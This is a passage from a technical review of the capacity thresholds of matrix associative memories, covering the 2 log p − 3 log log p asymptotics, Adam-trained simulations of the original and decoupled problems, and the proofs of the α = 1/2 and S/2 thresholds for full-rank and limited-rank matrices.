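where D is the distance from a vector of p independent standard Gaussian scores to the nearest vector in which the right answer wins. To find that vector, choose a height s, raise the right answer to s, and lower every competitor above s down to s. Raising the right answer costs about s², and lowering a competitor costs the square of its excess over s. The total is smallest when about s² competitors stick out above s, which gives

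s² ≈ 2 log p − 3 log log p.

Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the true threshold has this form too:

d² = p (2 log p − 3 log log p + smaller terms).

For d = 150, this gives about 2,400 associations if we drop the smaller terms, a load of 0.83 instead of 0.5. In the simplified model, s is about 2.7 at this size, whereas √(2 log p) is 3.9. The matrix lowers the scores of about nine competitors per input, too few to show up in a histogram of all the scores. Even with a trillion associations, the predicted threshold is about 0.61.

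To test the conjecture, Barnfield and colleagues trained matrices of seven sizes and located the threshold by finding where the norm of the trained matrix peaks. They fitted d²/p − 2 log p against log log p and found a slope of −2.97, close to the predicted −3.

### Simulations of the two problems

Giorlandino and colleagues compared the original and decoupled problems by training matrices on both with the cross-entropy loss. At full rank, this is a fair test of whether a solution exists. If some W stores every association, scaling it up drives the loss to zero, while any association that is not stored has a loss of at least log 2. The loss is also convex in W, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, although it may run out of steps before finding a solution.

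They used the Adam optimiser for up to 512 passes through the data, at 25 loads between 0.4 and 1, with five random data sets at each load. They went up to d = 500 for the original problem but only d = 150 for the decoupled one, because the decoupled problem needs much more memory. At d = 150 and the asymptotic threshold, it requires storing about 350 million numbers for the candidate vectors, compared with 230,000 in the original problem.

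In the full-rank case and at two lower ranks, the accuracy curves for the two problems nearly coincide, even away from the threshold. The training losses also agree. A separate experiment measured the largest p that a trained matrix could store without error, in dimensions d from 24 to 512. The two problems had different thresholds at small d, but the gap shrank as d grew and was within the error bars at d = 128.

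A straight line fitted to the thresholds against 1/log d for d ≥ 180 extrapolates to 0.50 ± 0.01 at infinite d. This is a long extrapolation, since 1/log d only falls from 0.19 to 0.16 between d = 180 and d = 512, and the log log p term means the correction is not really linear in 1/log d. But the conjectured formula explains why the fit works, because it predicts thresholds of about 0.82 at d = 180 and 0.77 at d = 512, and a line through those two points extrapolates to 0.51.

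### The proof for the original problem

With no limit on the rank, each constraint is linear in W. It can be written as

(u_μ − u_ρ)·We_μ > 0,

which restricts W to a half-space. The set of solutions is a convex cone, so there was good reason to expect RS to be exact. But the general theorems on convexity do not cover this model directly, and the decoupling was itself a conjecture. Barnfield and colleagues settled the threshold without replicas. They proved that, in the original problem with shared targets, some matrix stores all the associations with probability tending to one if α < 1/2, and no matrix does if α > 1/2. Both groups had conjectured the value 1/2 independently, and the proof came in a later version of Barnfield and colleagues' paper.

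The proof that solutions exist starts from the Hebbian matrix, which handles most inputs at any load below 1/2, and corrects the rest. It reserves a small block of d₁ coordinates and builds a Hebbian matrix on the others. It then lists the inputs whose correct answer does not outscore the others by a safe margin. For each of these, it adds a term u_μ e_μᵀ that acts only on the reserved coordinates, with a coefficient equal to the missing margin. These corrections change other scores only slightly, because the list contains a vanishing fraction of the inputs and the reserved coordinates are independent of the ones that determined the list.

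This argument applies only in the limit. The block has size d₁ = d/(log p)^(1/8), which is a fraction of d that tends to zero as p grows. At d = 150 and p = 1,530, the block would take up 117 of the 150 coordinates, and log p would have to exceed 100 million for it to take up less than a tenth of them.

The proof that no solution exists above 1/2 relies on a contradiction among the constraints. Suppose some combination of the matrices (u_μ − u_ρ)e_μᵀ with positive coefficients sums to zero. If W satisfied every constraint, its inner product with that combination would have to be both positive and zero.

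To build such a combination, one has to make the competitors imitate the right answers. Scale the vectors to length about 1. Barnfield and colleagues replace each u_μ with a much shorter vector x_μ, of length about √(d/p), in such a way that Σ x_μ e_μᵀ equals Σ u_μ e_μᵀ. They then give extra weight to the competitors that point strongly along x_μ, so that their weighted average comes out as x_μ. For this, the selected competitors need a component along x_μ of about d/√p standard deviations. Among p random vectors, the largest component is about √(2 log p). Suitable competitors therefore exist if

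d/√p < √(2 log p), or α > 1/2.

The resulting sum is only approximately zero, so the last step shows that small changes to the coefficients can cancel any small remainder while keeping every coefficient positive.

Barnfield and colleagues also study the case where p is proportional to d², without the logarithm. A matrix can then keep the right answers near the top, though it cannot rank every one first. They require each right answer to score higher than the average of the top fraction f of its competitors, which guarantees that it ranks in the top fraction f. The critical number of associations per weight, p/d², then equals the capacity of a perceptron with margin κ, where κ is the mean of the top fraction f of a standard Gaussian distribution. Below this load, training can satisfy the requirement for all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. For f = 0.1, κ is about 1.75 and Gardner's formula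 gives a capacity of 0.246, or about 5,500 associations at d = 150.

Gardner's calculation assumed independent patterns, whereas here all the inputs share their targets. Barnfield and colleagues derived the formula for shared targets by removing one association at a time and tracking the response, much as in the cavity method. So sharing does not affect the threshold in this regime either, which further supports the idea behind decoupling.

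### Matrices of limited rank

If W has rank at most m, the model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with m hidden units, W = ABᵀ, where A and B are d × m matrices. The set of solutions is no longer convex, because the average of two matrices of rank m can have rank 2m. Giorlandino and colleagues assumed RS anyway, and they label the resulting prediction a "claim" and the full-rank prediction a "result".

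Only the weight term changes. It now involves the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches space along its principal directions. A d × d matrix whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d has singular values σ that follow the quarter-circle law,

ρ(σ) = √(4 − σ²)/π for σ between 0 and 2.

As q → 1, the RS calculation reduces to choosing the matrix of rank m that aligns best with a random Gaussian matrix. The best choice keeps the m largest singular values and discards the rest. Let X be the cutoff above which a fraction m/d of the quarter-circle distribution lies. The capacity threshold is then

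α_c = S/2, with S = ∫_X^2 σ² ρ(σ) dσ.

S is the share of the random matrix's squared length that remains after the cut. At full rank, X = 0 and S = 1, which gives 1/2 again.

| Rank fraction m/d | Cutoff X | Share S | α_c | Associations for d = 150 | Free parameters, as a share of d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 1,530 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 1,390 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.623 | 0.311 | 1,010 | 44% |
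| 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.314 | 0.157 | 560 | 19% |

(A figure caption in the paper gives 0.46 for m/d = 0.5, but the formula gives 0.447.) The association counts use the asymptotic thresholds, so real networks of this size should again store more.

Halving the rank reduces the capacity by only about a tenth, because the discarded directions have the smallest singular values. The last column gives the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank m, which is m(2d − m). Capacity falls more slowly than this number, so low-rank matrices store more per free parameter. At m/d = 0.25, for example, a matrix has 44% of the parameters and 62% of the capacity of a full-rank matrix.

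RS usually gives only an upper bound on the capacity of a non-convex problem, such as the negative-margin perceptron. But Giorlandino and colleagues proved that S/2 is the exact threshold of the decoupled problem for every rank fraction. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, generated the first version of the proof, and the authors then worked with it to check and improve the argument. They had done the replica calculation without AI.

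The existence half of the proof follows Barnfield and colleagues but starts from a truncated Hebbian matrix, which keeps only the m largest singular values. Truncation lowers the mean score of the right answers from 1 to S. It also lowers the variance of the competitors from α/log p to αS/log p, so the highest competitor drops to about √(2αS). A typical right answer still wins if

S > √(2αS), or α < S/2.

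The sparse repair corrects the exceptions and uses a vanishing fraction of the rank. This half of the argument does not require the constraints of different inputs to be independent, so it also holds for the original problem.

To prove that no solution exists above S/2, they add up the constraints. If W stores everything, the total score of the right answers must exceed the total of the highest competing scores. Let L be the average length of the vectors We_μ, multiplied by √d. For every W of rank at most m, the total for the right answers is at most about √(pS) · L. The total for the competitors is at least about

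p · (√(2 log p)/d) · L = √(2αp) · L.

When α > S/2, the competitors' total is larger and W cannot be a solution. Adding up the constraints discards a lot of information, since W could satisfy the sum and still get some inputs wrong. The sum still gives the exact threshold, which is consistent with nearly all the right answers scoring just above the required minimum when the memory is full.

The competitors' bound is hard to prove because it must hold for every W at once, including matrices chosen after seeing the data. Giorlandino and colleagues check it on a finite grid of matrices fine enough to represent all the others. The logarithm of the number of grid points is of order p(log p)². For a fixed W, a single input's highest competitor falls noticeably short of the bar with probability at most e^(−(log p)⁷), which is far too large to sum over the whole grid. But the bound fails only if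 many inputs fall short together. In the decoupled problem these events are independent, so the probability that many inputs fall short is about e^(−c p(log p)⁵) for some constant c > 0, which is small enough for the sum.

The theorem establishes the threshold but not the rest of the RS solution. It does not prove that two random solutions of limited rank have a single overlap, that the RS formula gives the right solution volume, or that the singular values at capacity are those of the quarter-circle law above the cutoff X. The trained matrices match this last prediction closely in both problems. The limited-rank cases test it better, because a full-rank matrix with random Gaussian entries follows the quarter-circle law even before training.

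In the experiments, gradient descent reached accuracies consistent with the predicted thresholds, although it could have failed because the loss is not convex in A and B. Giorlandino and colleagues note that in other neural networks with similar rank constraints, the RS formula is also valid and gradient descent also succeeds, and they suggest that there may be a common reason.

For the original problem at limited rank, solutions exist at loads below S/2, and Barnfield and colleagues' theorem excludes them above 1/2. Nobody has proved whether a matrix of rank m can store all the associations at loads between these bounds. This open range is 0.447 to 0.5 at m/d = 0.5, and 0.311 to 0.5 at m/d = 0.25.

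Neither existing argument can close this gap. A positive combination of constraints that sums to zero rules out matrices of every rank, so it can exist only where there is no full-rank solution. Summing the constraints does account for rank, but extending the result from one matrix to all matrices relies on each input having its own competitors. The simulations suggest that the threshold is also S/2 in the original problem. However, decoupling cannot be valid for every rank. If m stays fixed while d grows, the length of We_μ varies substantially between inputs, and Giorlandino and colleagues expect the equivalence to fail.
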